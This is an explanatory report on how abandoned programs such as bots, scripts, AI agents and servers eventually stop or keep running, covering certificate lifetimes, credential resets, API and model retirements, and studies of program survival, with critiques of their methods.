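| From 15 March 2029 | 47 days | 24 days |

The last column applies if the owner renews by hand at the last moment and abandons the site at a random point in the certificate's life. Certificates issued before a change keep their original expiry dates, so a 398-day certificate issued on 14 March 2026 is valid until mid-April 2027.

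Individual suppliers can set stricter limits. *SSL/TLS Certificate* (2025), a notice to server administrators at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, warns that the maximum lifetime of certificates from the university's supplier will drop to 90 days on 31 December 2026, before the common limit reaches 100 days.

### What shorter certificates do to abandoned sites

A 47-day limit means renewing a certificate about eight times a year. Most owners will probably get tired of doing this by hand, and UW–Madison recommends ACME, a protocol for automatic renewal. A small program on the server runs on a schedule, without the owner's involvement. It requests a new certificate from the authority, puts the required file on the site to prove control of the domain, and installs the certificate.

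Shorter certificates thus have opposite effects on two groups of abandoned sites. Those with hand-renewed certificates fail sooner, while those whose owners gave in and automated may now last for years. Suppose that half of all owners automate under the 398-day limit and 80% do so under the 47-day limit, and ignore every other cause of failure. These shares are invented. For hand-renewed sites under the old limit, the share with a valid certificate t days after abandonment is 1 − t/398, so for all sites it is

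0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − t/398)

After 47 days, 94% of sites under the old limit still have a valid certificate, compared with 80% under the new one. The shares are equal after about 160 days. After 398 days, 50% of sites are still working under the old limit and 80% under the new one. Over a couple of years, shorter certificates could well keep more abandoned sites working, but anyone who measured survival only in the first few months would conclude the opposite.

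Automatic renewal can also break. The certificate authority may retire the version of the interface that the renewal program uses, or the domain name may lapse. Visitors then notice sooner if the site has a shorter-lived certificate. If renewal breaks the day after a 398-day certificate arrives, the site can run normally for another year, but with a 47-day certificate it has less than seven weeks. Shorter certificates therefore help attentive owners find the fault early, but they also make abandoned sites fail sooner.

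### The Moltbook reset

Moltbook may be the closest thing to a natural experiment on what happens when a service cancels everyone's tokens. On 31 January 2026, researchers at the security company Wiz found that anyone could read and change the network's database. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the database exposed 1.5 million tokens, enough to impersonate every agent on the network. About 17,000 people owned these agents, an average of 88 each.

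The standard response to such a leak is to cancel the tokens and issue new ones. This was awkward at Moltbook because agents proved their identity only by token, and owners had no login page or password recovery. BeyondMachines reports two solutions from the security researcher Jameson O'Reilly, who had independently found the same fault. Moltbook could let each agent exchange its old token for a new one during a grace period, or it could email new tokens to the owners. A well-written agent running unattended might manage the exchange by itself, but an email would go to an owner who might never read it.

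*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) analyzes 226,938 posts and a sample of the comments from Moltbook's first two weeks. It reports that a breach forced the network offline for about 44 hours, and that all agents' tokens had been reset when it returned on 3 February.

Li wanted to separate agents that ran by themselves from those that people were prompting. Most agents used software that woke them on a regular cycle, at intervals of four hours or more, so Li measured how regular each agent's posts were. The measure is the coefficient of variation:

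CoV = standard deviation of the gaps between posts / average gap

An agent that posts exactly every four hours has a coefficient of variation (CoV) of 0. Li classed agents with a CoV below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as human-influenced. Only 9,838 of the 55,932 agents had posted at least five times, the minimum for classification. Of these, 15.3% were classed as autonomous and 54.8% as human-influenced.

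Li then looked at 629 agents classified as autonomous in the initial period, up to about 5 February. In the extended period, which ran to 10 February, 474 of them (75.4%) posted nothing. Because Li gives two incompatible accounts of the restart, it is unclear whether the reset locked these agents out.

In one passage, Li writes that regular agents needed their owners to notice the outage and re-authenticate. On this reading, an owner who was prompting an agent would quickly notice the problem and get a new token, while an unattended agent would keep failing. Li's evidence is that 87.7% of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart were irregular, compared with 36.9% overall.

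Elsewhere Li writes that regular agents "required no manual reconfiguration" and resumed before people came back. The evidence is that the share of active agents counted as autonomous rose from 9.2% just before the shutdown to 47.9% between 3 and 6 February, and was still 39.3% between 7 and 10 February.

The numbers could all be right, since irregular agents might have dominated the first six hours and regular ones the following days, but the two explanations contradict each other. If Moltbook had reset every token and required owners to fetch new ones, an unattended agent could not have posted. Regular agents could have resumed without help only if some tokens survived or the agents could exchange them, and Wiz doesn't mention a reset.

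The evidence for the first reading is weaker than it looks. The 87.7% and 36.9% figures already appeared in the version of the paper that Li released on 7 February, which used a different sample and required only three posts per agent. The later version changed the method and found 54.8% of agents irregular, but kept the old comparison. The early returners are still unusually irregular compared with 54.8%, but by much less.

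A bigger problem is that the shutdown makes a regular agent look irregular. An agent that posted ten times, every four hours except during the shutdown, would have eight four-hour gaps and one 44-hour gap. The average gap would be 8.4 hours and the standard deviation 12.6, which gives a CoV of 1.5. Li's thresholds would class this agent as human-influenced. Li describes removing gaps of under one second, but nothing that would remove the shutdown. If the 44-hour gap stayed in, returning after the restart would have caused regular agents to be misclassified.

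The same flaw would distort the figure of 474. An agent that posted every few hours both before and after the shutdown would have had too high a CoV to be among the 629. The 629 would then consist largely of agents that had posted only before the shutdown or only after it, and those that had already stopped would post nothing later.

Even without this flaw, the 75.4% wouldn't measure the effect of the reset. The initial period continued for about two days after the restart, so some of the 474 agents may have obtained new tokens, posted again and then stopped for another reason. Li thinks many of them were experiments their owners had abandoned. The paper gives no equivalent figure for human-influenced agents, so there is no way to tell whether unattended agents disappeared faster than the rest. Dropping out was probably common among all agents, since 82% posted fewer than five times.

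The jump to 47.9% is also weak evidence for the second reading. Agents that joined after the restart received new tokens when they registered, so they could post regularly without going through the reset. Li measured the share of active agents, which newcomers can raise even if none of the old agents return.

Even the timing of the shutdown is uncertain. Li says it lasted from 17:35 UTC on 31 January to 13:25 on 3 February, which is almost 68 hours. A start on 1 February, the date Li gives elsewhere, would fit the 44 hours. It would also fit Wiz's timeline better, because Wiz first contacted Moltbook at 21:48 on 31 January, four hours after the site had supposedly gone offline. Both dates put all of 2 February inside the shutdown, but Li counts 101 comments from four very busy accounts that day, and *MoltNet* (2026), another study of the network, lists four datasets that cover it. The shutdown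 may have been only partial.

The data are therefore consistent with a reset that stopped many unattended agents, but they can't show how many. A better test would take the agents that were posting regularly before the shutdown, calculate their CoV from those posts alone, and record when each next posted. It would still need evidence of which owners had stepped in.

### Keys that never expire

Many credentials have no expiry date. The access keys that programs use to identify themselves to AWS work until somebody deactivates or deletes them, or until the account closes. AWS advises customers to replace old keys but doesn't cancel a key just because of its age.

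In 2024 Datadog, a cloud monitoring company, found that 60% of the AWS user identities it examined had an access key more than a year old. The same was true of 62% of Google Cloud service accounts, which are identities for programs, and 46% of applications registered with Microsoft's identity service. All of these keys would have stopped working under npm's 90-day limit.

An old key may belong to a program that someone still maintains. Datadog's data come from companies that pay for monitoring, and they presumably maintain much of what they run. Leaked keys may be a better guide to what happens when nobody acts. GitGuardian, which searches public code for passwords and keys published by mistake, reported in 2025 that 70% of the working secrets it had found in 2022 were still valid. The owners had an urgent reason to cancel them, but in most cases neither they nor the provider had done so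 after more than two years.

Expired credentials are probably not the usual reason abandoned automation stops. A nightly job that copies files to AWS with a key from 2019 is likely to have a valid key for as long as the account stays open, and will probably stop because the card that pays the bill fails. Even so, a key with no expiry date can stop working, because a provider can change its rules at any time, as npm did with its classic tokens.

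## Changed and closed interfaces

An abandoned program can stop because a service it calls has changed, even if its hosting is paid for and its credential is valid. The program still sends the same request, but the service now requires a different one or charges for the old one. Some changes stop the program at its next run, others leave it running with wrong output, and a few have no effect until somebody updates the machine.

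### Kinds of change

When a provider redesigns an API, it usually publishes the new version at a new address and keeps the old one open for a while. It also issues a deprecation notice, which usually gives the date when it will withdraw the old version. Requests to the old version work normally until the withdrawal and then return an error, so an abandoned program fails suddenly, on a date that was predictable from the notice.

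Providers sometimes withdraw an API version in stages. The *Changelog* of X, formerly Twitter, dates the deprecation of version 1.1's live-stream function to 14 March 2023 and that of its search functions to 28 September. A bot that relied on search could therefore have kept working about six months longer than one that relied on the live stream.

A smaller change may affect only one field, a named item in the service's reply. On 20 December 2022 Twitter removed the "source" field, which named the app behind each tweet. *Auditing the Compliance and Enforcement of Twitter's Advertising Policy* (2023) had used that field to identify advertisements, and its data collection was still under way when the field disappeared. An unattended program that requires the field would crash, but one that treats a missing field as blank would keep collecting tweets every night and find no advertisements among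 them.

Changing a field's format can have the same effect. In February 2025, X changed the field for a user's affiliation from a single account number to a list of numbers. A script that compares the field with one known number might never find a match again, and it would log no error.

Silent failures are hardest to spot when the provider keeps a field but changes how it is calculated. GitHub gives each project a percentage score for having recommended documents such as a code of conduct. *Individual context-free online community health indicators* (2023) reports that some projects' scores fell from 100% although the files were still there. The researchers noticed because they were checking projects by hand, and they left the score out of their study. An unattended script recording the score every month would have logged a false decline.

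When a service starts charging for access, it normally refuses an abandoned program's requests immediately, but a new usage limit can stop the program for just part of each month. By November 2025, X allowed free users 500 posts a month. If the count restarts on the first of the month, a bot that posts every hour reaches the limit on the 21st, gets errors for about ten days, and then resumes by itself.

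When a provider closes a whole service, every program that calls it fails at once, and changing the request does not help. Biggs wrote his stock bot because Google was closing Allo, a chat app that could show share prices.

Installed copies of a runtime (the software that executes a program's code) or a library (code that the program borrows) keep working after their maintainers stop supporting them. Official support for Python 2 ended in January 2020, yet a script written for it still runs on any machine where Python 2 is installed. The script breaks when a person or an automatic update replaces the old software.

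A library that connects to a changing service stops working sooner. Discord changed its API often, and each change could take Biggs's bot down until its library, discord.py, was updated. The library's maintainer then burned out and ended the project. Biggs switched to a copy that other people maintained, but an abandoned bot would have had no one to make the switch.

### Twitter in 2023

On 1 February 2023 Twitter announced that it would end free access to its API. Fortune's *Bots can make Twitter a better place to be* (2023) notes that developers had one week's notice and faced prices starting at $149. The deadline slipped, and Twitter didn't publish its new plans until 29 March. In an email to developers, Twitter (2023) offered a free plan that let a program publish up to 1,500 tweets a month, about two an hour, but not read anyone else's. A plan that allowed some reading cost $100 a month.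 Accounts that had not switched to a new plan would be affected by 29 April at the latest.

For most small bots that only posted, the free plan was generous enough. Someone still had to sign up for it.

Alan Levine, who writes CogDogBlog, saw how this affected abandoned bots. In 2017 and 2018 he helped teach a course in which students built Twitter bots from a shared Google spreadsheet. The students had long since moved on, but at least three of their bots were still posting in April 2023. Around 20 April Twitter suspended a large number of apps. Techrights' *Flaming Twitter* (2023) describes how the suspensions broke one of the site's own bots overnight.

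Levine got his suspended bot, @isamericagrate, working again. He logged in to Twitter's developer site, moved the account to the free plan, created a new project, attached the old app to it, generated new keys and pasted them into the spreadsheet. He found the site confusing, but he didn't have to change the bot's code. Twitter allowed the bot to post for free both before and after the suspension, so the obstacle was the sign-up procedure. A suspended student bot would have needed the same procedure, but nobody would have been there to complete it.

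Levine expected the repair to last only until 29 April, because the spreadsheet sent its requests to version 1.1. But Twitter didn't withdraw that version all at once. Its search functions were not listed as deprecated until September, and the new free plan used version 1.1 for uploading pictures. Levine also revived a site that collected replies to a daily creative challenge. The free plan didn't permit reading tweets, but the site could still read them through the old version. Twitter's published deadlines therefore don't reliably show when a particular bot stopped.

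Other bots stopped because their owners decided to shut them down. Liberate Science, a small organisation, had run a bot since 2017 that announced new psychology preprints, papers that researchers share before peer review. It later added bots for two more preprint servers. Liberate Science's *Shutting down our preprint bots* (2023) explains that all three stopped posting on 13 February, partly because free access was ending. People were also leaving Twitter, and other people had already set up replacement bots on Mastodon. The bots already cost $99 a year for a custom news feed hosted on Glitch and about $600 a year for the automation service Zapier, whose bill had risen with the number of psychology papers. Liberate Science also doubted that 1,500 posts a month would be enough in the long run.

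Vice's *Twitter's latest chaotic move will kill the site's best bots* quotes someone who helped run a bot for tracing the sources of artwork and refused to pay thousands of dollars a month to keep it running. Like Liberate Science, this person was still involved and made a choice, so the bot should not be counted as abandoned automation, even though a changed interface prompted the decision.

Attentive owners shut down their bots sooner than Twitter shut down some abandoned ones. Liberate Science stopped its bots in February because it expected a cut-off, while the students' bots were still posting in April. If Liberate Science had vanished in 2022, its bots might well have lasted until the April suspensions. Any that survived the suspensions would have lost their news feed when Glitch closed in July 2025.

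No one seems to have published a count of the accounts that stopped because of the 2023 changes. Mendoza (2023), in *RIP Twitter bots*, wrote of "thousands" of bots, but this was a forecast from the day after the announcement. A survey described in CJR's *Q&A* (2023) found that the charges had affected more than 100 projects, but these were academic research projects.

The nearest measurement is VOX-Pol's *The Last Twitter Census*, which compares two large random samples of English-language accounts, one from just before Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and one from January 2023. Activity by automated accounts fell sharply between them. But the second sample predates the end of free access, and many of the deactivated accounts had posted sexual content or apparent financial scams, so rule enforcement probably explains much of the fall.

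Someone with old Twitter data could still try to count the abandoned bots that were cut off. They would take accounts that were posting automatically in January 2023, find the date of each one's last automated post, and look for a farewell message, since several owners who quit said goodbye to their followers. An account that stopped mid-routine around 20 April without a farewell was more likely to have been abandoned before it was cut off.

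Bots that still worked after 2023 needed attention again in 2026. On 6 February X began to charge by use and kept free access only for "public utility" apps such as official weather alerts. It gave recently active free users a single $10 voucher. A WordPress user, wpsi1, then reported that a plugin had stopped posting to X and showed an error about missing credits, though it posted perhaps a dozen times a month. Another user replied that the plugin still worked on two of their three websites. Unspent vouchers might explain this, in which case an abandoned bot could have kept posting until its $10 ran out. In April X also replaced its $200 monthly plan with payment by use (Duong, 2026, *X replaces its $200 entry-level API plan with a pay-per-use model*).

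### Reddit's free allowance

Reddit also began to charge for its API in 2023, but the change affected small bots much less than Twitter's did. From 1 July, a program that identified itself with a token could make 100 requests a minute for free, compared with ten without a token. Popular phone apps such as Apollo and RIF, which fetched pages for huge numbers of readers, shut down. A typical hobby bot, however, used a tiny fraction of the allowance and could continue to read and write posts, whereas Twitter's free plan did not allow reading.

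Sheehan's timestamp bot needed both. It even used Reddit as its database, sending itself private messages about the posts it had already handled. All of this fit within the new limits, but Sheehan gave Reddit's new charges as one reason for retiring the bot, along with the closure of its free host and a lack of interest.

A small program can also lose its source of data when the operators of a larger service it depends on cannot afford the new price. The site that ranked Reddit bots got its data from Pushshift, an archive of Reddit posts. Sheehan expected the charges to force Pushshift to close and thought the ranking site might close too.

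### What happens when old code runs again

No such large experiment exists for bots, but researchers have rerun thousands of old notebooks. A notebook is a document that mixes code, text and results, and scientists often publish one alongside a paper. The newest large study, *Automated Modernization of Machine Learning Engineering Notebooks for Reproducibility* (Jin, Wang and Nie, 2026), uses notebooks from 75 competitions on Kaggle, a site where people compete to build the most accurate predictive model. The oldest dated from September 2016 and the newest from no later than May 2025.

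The researchers kept only notebooks that used no outside data and had once run successfully on Kaggle in ten minutes or less, which left 12,106. They ran each one up to ten times with a recent copy of Kaggle's standard software and compared its score with the original. About 26% of the notebooks reproduced their results.

| Outcome | Score reproduced | Different score | No result file |
|---|---|---|---|
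| No error | 1,271 | 580 | 56 |
| At least one error | 1,900 | 1,466 | 6,536 |

Another 297 notebooks failed in every attempt, nearly all because they ran out of time.

For example, one notebook used XGBoost, a popular library for predictive models, in a competition with seven classes numbered 1 to 7. Newer versions of XGBoost require the numbering to start at 0, so the notebook now crashes during training. In a hand-checked sample of 368 failing notebooks, library problems accounted for 55% of crashes and other problems with the software environment for 39%.

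The 26% figure probably overstates how well unattended scripts would hold up. The researchers let notebooks continue past errors, so one that failed to draw a chart could still produce the right predictions. An ordinary script usually stops at the first error its author didn't plan for. Only 1,907 of the notebooks, or 16%, ran without an error. Of those, 580, or about 30%, produced a different score and may have failed silently.

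Some of these differences may come from the testing method. Kaggle keeps many of its test sets secret, so Jin and colleagues scored the notebooks on data held back from the public training sets. They also counted a notebook as reproducible if a statistical test failed to detect a difference from its original score. A notebook whose score varies a lot between runs passes that test more easily.

Jin and colleagues also tried to give each notebook the Python version and libraries of its own time, but this reduced the share that reproduced to 12%. Kaggle no longer offered copies of its standard software that were more than two years old, so the researchers had to guess which versions each notebook had used, and 365 of the reconstructed set-ups failed to install or took too long. An abandoned script on an untouched machine still has its original libraries, so the result doesn't show that old software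 stops working if left alone.

The study estimates the damage to an abandoned script when a host replaces the software it runs on. It does not give an annual failure rate, because it pools notebooks up to nine years old and a script's libraries might never change. It also excludes the risk from remote services, because the notebooks used locally supplied data.

Studies of scientific notebooks mix decay with faults present from the start. *A Study of Scientific Computational Notebook Quality* (2026) tested 19 notebooks and found only two fully reproducible. Of the 15 that clearly failed, 11 lacked data files that the researchers had never put in the project's folder or linked to, so an outsider could not have run them even on the day of publication. Only three failures involved a missing function or an unavailable library version, which might be decay.

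Samuel, Mietchen and colleagues (2026), in *Containing the Reproducibility Gap*, reran 443 notebooks linked to biomedical papers. They put each project in a container, an isolated package of software, and used the code itself to work out which libraries the project needed. An earlier attempt had installed only the libraries that the scientists listed. The new method fixed 66.7% of the earlier library failures, so many of those failures may have come from incomplete lists as much as from age. Even then, 53.7% matched their original output poorly, partly because some notebooks use random numbers and give different results on each run.

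### Retired AI models

AI agents depend on a model, an interface that other programs can do without. Most agents call a model by name on the provider's machines. Providers regularly retire old models to make room for new ones, so an agent tied to one model will stop working when the provider retires that model, even if the agent's owner never learns of the retirement.

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialised variants and image models. Models labelled "preview" may get only two weeks, and safety or legal concerns can shorten any of these periods. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* sets a minimum of 60 days. Both companies email customers who are still using a model due for retirement. After a model is retired, Anthropic's API returns a 404 ("not found") error to any request for it.

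OpenAI gave three months' notice, instead of six, for the shutdown of two of its best-known model families. It announced on 14 October 2026 that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would shut down on 14 January 2027. Complaints appeared in a thread on OpenAI's developer forum that the required notice was missing.

An absent owner can't use the notice, so the model's total life matters more. The date in a model's full name is usually close to its release:

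| Model | Date in name | Shutdown | Approximate life | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3 | 7 March 2024 | 20 April 2026 | 25 months | 60 days |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 19 February 2025 | 19 February 2026 | 12 months | 114 days |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 30 November 2026 | 14 months | 61 days |
| GPT-4o mini | 18 July 2024 | 14 January 2027 | 30 months | 92 days |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 16 months | 183 days |
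| GPT-5.4 nano | 17 March 2026 | 1 April 2027 | 12 months | 182 days |

Anthropic's page lists 11 retired models with dates in their names. They lasted between 12 and 25 months, with a median of 14. If an owner picked a model on its release day and disappeared at a random point in its 14-month life, the agent would have seven months on average before the model was retired. Choosing the newest model gives the agent more time. Anthropic doesn't plan to retire Claude Fable 5.2 before 9 November 2027, so an agent that starts using it in December 2026 should have at least ten months.

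When Anthropic retires Claude Opus 4.5 in January 2027, requests will fail even if they leave the date out of the model's name and ask for plain "claude-opus-4-5". Changing the name to a newer model's does not always fix the problem. Many older programs set a "temperature", which controls how much a model's answers vary. Recent Claude models reject any setting other than the default, and the API version of 21 October 2026 rejects the parameter altogether. An agent that switched models but kept its old temperature could get a 400 error, which means the request is invalid, instead of a 404.

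Providers can also shut down the tools around a model. OpenAI scheduled Agent Builder, its tool for assembling agents, to shut down on 30 November 2026, along with the feature that stored reusable prompts on OpenAI's servers. An agent that fetched its instructions from those servers would fail even if its model were still available.

Many people use these models through another company, which may set its own retirement dates. DigitalOcean, which hosts models from several developers, gives 14 days' notice before retiring one, though it may follow the developer's schedule for commercial models. Amazon and Google decide when to retire the Claude models they run themselves. The automation company Make lets people build workflows without writing code, so some owners may never have considered that they depended on a particular model. Make's *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026*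 warned that any workflow using Claude Sonnet 4 or Opus 4 would fail after that date.

An owner can avoid retirement dates by running an open-weight model, one whose files the developer has published, on their own machine. Nobody can withdraw the downloaded copy, but the agent then depends on that machine, which must be powerful enough to run the model, and on every other service it calls.

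## How many unattended programs stop, and which keep running

Unpaid bills, expired credentials and changed interfaces can all stop an abandoned program, but that doesn't show how often they do. To find out, a researcher would need to list programs while they were all still running, and record when each program's owner abandoned it, when it stopped, and why.

A list made later leaves out programs that disappeared early. Without the date of abandonment, a program that ran alone for five years looks the same as one that somebody repaired last week. If the cause isn't recorded, a program its owner switched off can't be distinguished from one that stopped because a payment card expired. No published study seems to have all four items, though some have one or two.

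### Agents that went silent

The largest count comes from Moltbook, the social network for AI agents. For *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) collected its posts and comments over 40 days, ending on 9 March 2026. Of 120,852 agents, 53,809 had posted or commented at least five times. The researchers classed 49,891 of these (92.7%) as stopped because they had not posted or commented in the last two days of the collection.

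The researchers compare this with Reddit, where 50–60% of new users stay beyond their first week. The two figures measure different things, because a Moltbook agent that posts every three days has a one-in-three chance of counting as stopped, whereas a Reddit user who visits that often counts as having stayed.

A silent agent may also still be running. Moltbook's agents typically run on their owners' computers through OpenClaw, a program that wakes them every 30 minutes by default. The agent then downloads a checklist from Moltbook and works through it, but it could do this for a week without posting. *Fast Response or Silence* (2026), another study of the network, acknowledges that outsiders can't see these wake-ups. Moltbook also rewrote the checklist around 1 March, and the number of daily posts halved. Some agents may therefore have gone quiet just before the cut-off because their instructions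 had changed.

Many owners probably switched their agents off, since taking part earned them nothing and they generally had to pay for each call to a language model. An agent could also stop when its budget ran out. Zerhoudi and colleagues did not record why agents stopped. The largest group of stopped agents was last active around 1–2 February, which they attribute to a wave of newcomers who didn't stay. Moltbook's shutdown and token reset came at almost the same time, so some of these agents may have been locked out instead.

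Most accounts were active too briefly for unpaid bills, changed interfaces or expired credentials to be a likely reason they stopped. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) measured the time between the first and last recorded action of 15,082 Moltbook accounts. The median was 2.48 minutes, and 23.6% of accounts lasted a day and 13.1% three days. Owners briefly trying out an agent and scripts creating accounts in bulk are better explanations. The average lifespan also fell from 85 hours for the earliest arrivals to 0.7 hours for the latest, but much of this fall is an artefact, because an account opened an hour before the data ended could not show a lifespan of more than an hour.

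A longer record suggests that most of the silent agents never came back. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, followed Moltbook until 6 October. The number of weekly active agents peaked near 124,000 during the launch, then fell to less than a tenth of that. By the end, only a few tens of new agents were joining each day, though the remaining agents still wrote about 10,000 posts a day.

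These stops were not independent. Wiz had found an average of 88 registered agents per owner. At that average, the 49,891 silent agents would belong to fewer than 600 people, and one person losing interest could stop dozens of them. The real number of owners is probably higher, because most registered agents never posted.

### A network with a post-mortem

A much smaller case comes with some causes. The daimon network was a group of AI agents that were meant to wake every 30 minutes, act and go back to sleep. One of them, thoth (2026), in *Network Post-Mortem*, listed what had become of five agents by 28 February 2026:

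| Agent | Reported state | Reported cause |
|---|---|---|
| daimon | Dormant since 21 February, after 3 cycles | None |
| golem | Dormant after 116 cycles | "operator stopped" |
| SHADOWMON | No sign of activity | Unknown |
| drdaimon | No sign of activity | Unknown |
| thoth | Running, at cycle 38 | Its operator still paid for computing |

At one cycle every half hour, daimon's three cycles would have taken about an hour and a half. The post-mortem attributes the deaths to operators who stopped caring and to a theft of 1.365 ether, a cryptocurrency, after which most operators supposedly stopped running their agents. But the theft happened on 28 February, the date on the post-mortem. Daimon had stopped a week earlier, so the theft can't explain why it stopped, though it might explain some later departures.

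The post-mortem is also weak evidence about the rest of the network. It mentions 38 registered agents but gives the state of only five. The AI agent that wrote it had little access to what the operators were thinking. Even "operator stopped" is ambiguous, since the operator could have switched golem off or let a bill go unpaid.

The end of another agent on the network is easier to classify, because it resulted from something its owner chose to do. In *mycel*, TioGlo describes an agent that GitHub's scheduler woke every half hour and that saved its memory to its own repository. On 12 March 2026 the owner archived the repository, which made it read-only, so the agent could no longer save anything there.

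### How often people remove automation

Deliberate removal is better documented. In *GHAgentCI*, Ogenrwot, Delgado Cervantes and colleagues (2026) searched the histories of more than 196,000 GitHub repositories for workflows that call an AI coding agent, for example to review proposed changes. They found 6,345 repositories that had used one. Another 174 repositories removed their workflows on the day they adopted them. Among the rest, an estimated 10% had no such workflow left after a month, 20% after three months and 44% after a year.

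People were most likely to remove these workflows early on. The hazard rate was about 1.3 a year in the first month and about 0.5 a year between the third and twelfth months. Many removals were also linked. For example, 33 repositories belonging to the software company Pulumi dropped one kind of agent set-up file together, and 32 repositories of packages for the statistics language R all stopped on 13 September 2026.

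We can learn little about abandoned programs from these figures, because a workflow file disappears from a repository only when someone changes the repository. Ogenrwot and colleagues checked whether a file was present without checking whether it ran. A workflow whose key expired in March could fail every night until December and still count as present. They also left out 143,943 repositories, which would be the natural place to look for abandoned workflows, because nobody had changed them in the past year.

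Owners who are still around often remove their programs deliberately, so any count that mixes attended and abandoned programs will include many such removals. Decay should account for a larger share of endings among abandoned programs, because no owner is there to shut them down, but nobody has measured that share.

### Web tools followed from publication

The nearest thing to a proper test comes from biology. Researchers often publish a paper about a web tool, such as one that compares protein sequences, and include its address. A list of such papers therefore provides a set of programs that nearly all worked on a known date, including those that later vanished.

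Kern, Fehlmann and Keller (2020), in *On the lifetime of bioinformatics web services*, collected 2,396 tools published since 2010 and tried to load each one's page every day for 133 days, starting on 13 April 2020. About 90% of the tools from 2019 and 2020 were available, compared with about 50% of those from 2010. If the older tools failed at a constant rate, their hazard rate was about 0.07 a year, far below the invented 1.5 a year for a bot like Sample's. Some of the tools still had maintainers. Research institutions hosted 71.6% of the tools, so many probably had no separate hosting bill to go unpaid.

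Over the whole period, 31% of the tools always loaded, 48.4% loaded on some days and 20.6% never did. On the first day, 25.7% were down, so a single check would have overstated the number of permanent stops. Among the tools that loaded on only some days, the median outage lasted one day.

Kern and colleagues then tried to revive some tools by emailing the scientists responsible for 47 of them, all from 2019 and 2020, that had been down for the first two weeks. More than half replied, nearly all on the same day. Fourteen tools were working again a day later, and about half of the 47 eventually came back. The revived tools had stopped while unattended and would have looked abandoned to an outsider, but their owners were easy to reach and willing to fix them.

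The scientists gave some reasons for the outages, but the paper doesn't tabulate them. In an earlier study, *Computational Biology Resources Lack Persistence and Usability* (2008), Veretnik, Fink and Bourne found that 14% of four-year-old web tools no longer seemed to be active, but they could only speculate that funding had ended, staff had left or interest had shifted.

The four main sources compare as follows:

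| Source | List made at the start | Date of abandonment | Date of stopping | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | No; agents join the list when they post | No | Last post or comment | No |
| Ogenrwot and colleagues | No; they chose repositories still active in 2026 | No | Date someone removed the file | Removal only |
| Kern and colleagues | Yes, from published papers | No | Only for stops within the 133 days | Some, by email |
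| thoth | No | No | For one agent | For one agent |

None of them has the date of abandonment, which may be the hardest item to get because people rarely announce that they have lost interest in a bot.

### Servers that nobody uses

Some forgotten machines stay on for years. In *Zombie/Comatose Servers Redux*, Koomey and Taylor (2017) searched monitoring data from company data centres for "comatose" servers, which had shown no sign of network, user, memory or processor activity for at least six months. In 2014, about 30% of the 4,000 servers in their first sample were comatose. When they added more data centres in 2015, the figure was about 25% for companies that had done nothing about the problem. About 30% of virtual machines, which are simulated computers that share a physical one, were also comatose.

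No one knows what an orphaned server is for, but the company still supplies everything required to run it, including electricity, and pays for it along with the servers it needs. Koomey and Taylor write that few companies can identify their orphaned servers and that many don't know how many servers they have.

Four of the five original data centres stayed in the study for a second year. Their managers acted once they could see the waste, and the share of comatose servers fell from 34% to 8%, so these machines had kept running largely because nobody had looked for them.

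The comatose server figure mostly counts machines that have outlasted their purpose, and it leaves out forgotten scripts that still do their jobs. Koomey and Taylor divided time into 15-minute intervals and called a server active if it was busy in at least 5% of them. A nightly backup that takes ten minutes would keep a server busy for only one or two of the day's 96 intervals, so the server would fall into a middle group that they called idle.

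The worldwide total is also uncertain. Anthesis Group's *30% of Servers Are Sitting Comatose* (2015) estimated it at about ten million comatose servers, worth $30 billion, but the share of comatose servers it used came from the first five data centres. According to Koomey's *Our newest work on comatose/zombie servers, out this week*, the second sample was larger, with more than 16,000 physical servers and 32,000 virtual machines. Both samples are more than ten years old, and companies have since moved much of their computing to rented machines, where an idle server has its own line on the bill.

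In January 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, surveyed 418 IT and security professionals and found that 82% of enterprises had AI agents they hadn't known about, The Paypers reports. An agent unknown to the security department may still have an owner who checks it regularly, so this isn't a count of abandoned agents. Token Security, the company that commissioned the survey, also has an interest in the result.

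### A worm without its operators

PlugX is a remote-control program that spies have used for more than 15 years. In 2020 a group called Mustang Panda, which researchers link to China, began using a version that spreads by itself. It copies itself to any USB drive plugged into an infected computer and hides the drive's real contents. When someone opens the drive on another computer and clicks what looks like their folder, the worm infects that computer too. It then contacts a server at a fixed address and waits for commands.

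By September 2023 nothing answered at that address. Two researchers at the security company Sekoia rented it for $7 and set up their own server. Aimé and Meslay (2024) report in *Unplugging PlugX* that the server was soon receiving about 1,000 requests a second. Over the next six months they saw requests from 90,000 to 100,000 internet addresses a day, and from 2.5 million addresses in total, in more than 170 countries. They had expected a few thousand victims, according to The Record.

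The worm had lost its control server and its operators, but it could still run on its victims' computers, electricity and internet connections, which they usually supplied without knowing it. It didn't need an open account or a valid token. If an owner threw out an infected computer, a USB drive that still carried the worm could infect the next one.

PlugX is a poor guide to how long one program lasts. The worm's main file dates from 7 July 2020, so the worm as a whole had survived for more than three years when the addresses were counted, but an individual copy might have been installed the week before. The number of addresses also doesn't show how many computers were infected, because several computers in an office can share one address and a home computer's address can change every few days. Nobody outside the group seems to know when the operators gave up the server, so it is also unknown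 how long the worm ran without them.

Governments later removed some copies. The Justice Department says the FBI deleted the worm from about 4,258 computers and networks in the United States under warrants that ran until January 2025. In a separate clean-up in ten countries, Sekoia's server sent 59,475 disinfection files to 5,539 addresses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal*. Both clean-ups were small compared with the 90,000 addresses seen each day. PlugX's built-in self-delete command leaves infected USB drives untouched, so a cleaned computer can catch the worm again.

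### Requests to storage that had gone

Old software can also keep requesting files long after someone has deleted them. Amazon's storage service, S3, keeps files in named areas called buckets. Once an owner deletes a bucket, another customer can usually register its name. In November 2024 the security company watchTowr began searching public code, documentation and software for references to deleted buckets. It registered about 150 of the names and recorded what was requested and by whom.

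watchTowr's *8 Million Requests Later* reports more than eight million requests in two months. The requested files included software updates, programs for Windows, Linux and macOS, and settings for remote-access equipment. The requests came from banks, universities, military networks and government bodies, including NASA. watchTowr spent a little over $400 and could have sent harmful files in reply. Amazon has since taken over the buckets so that nobody else can register them.

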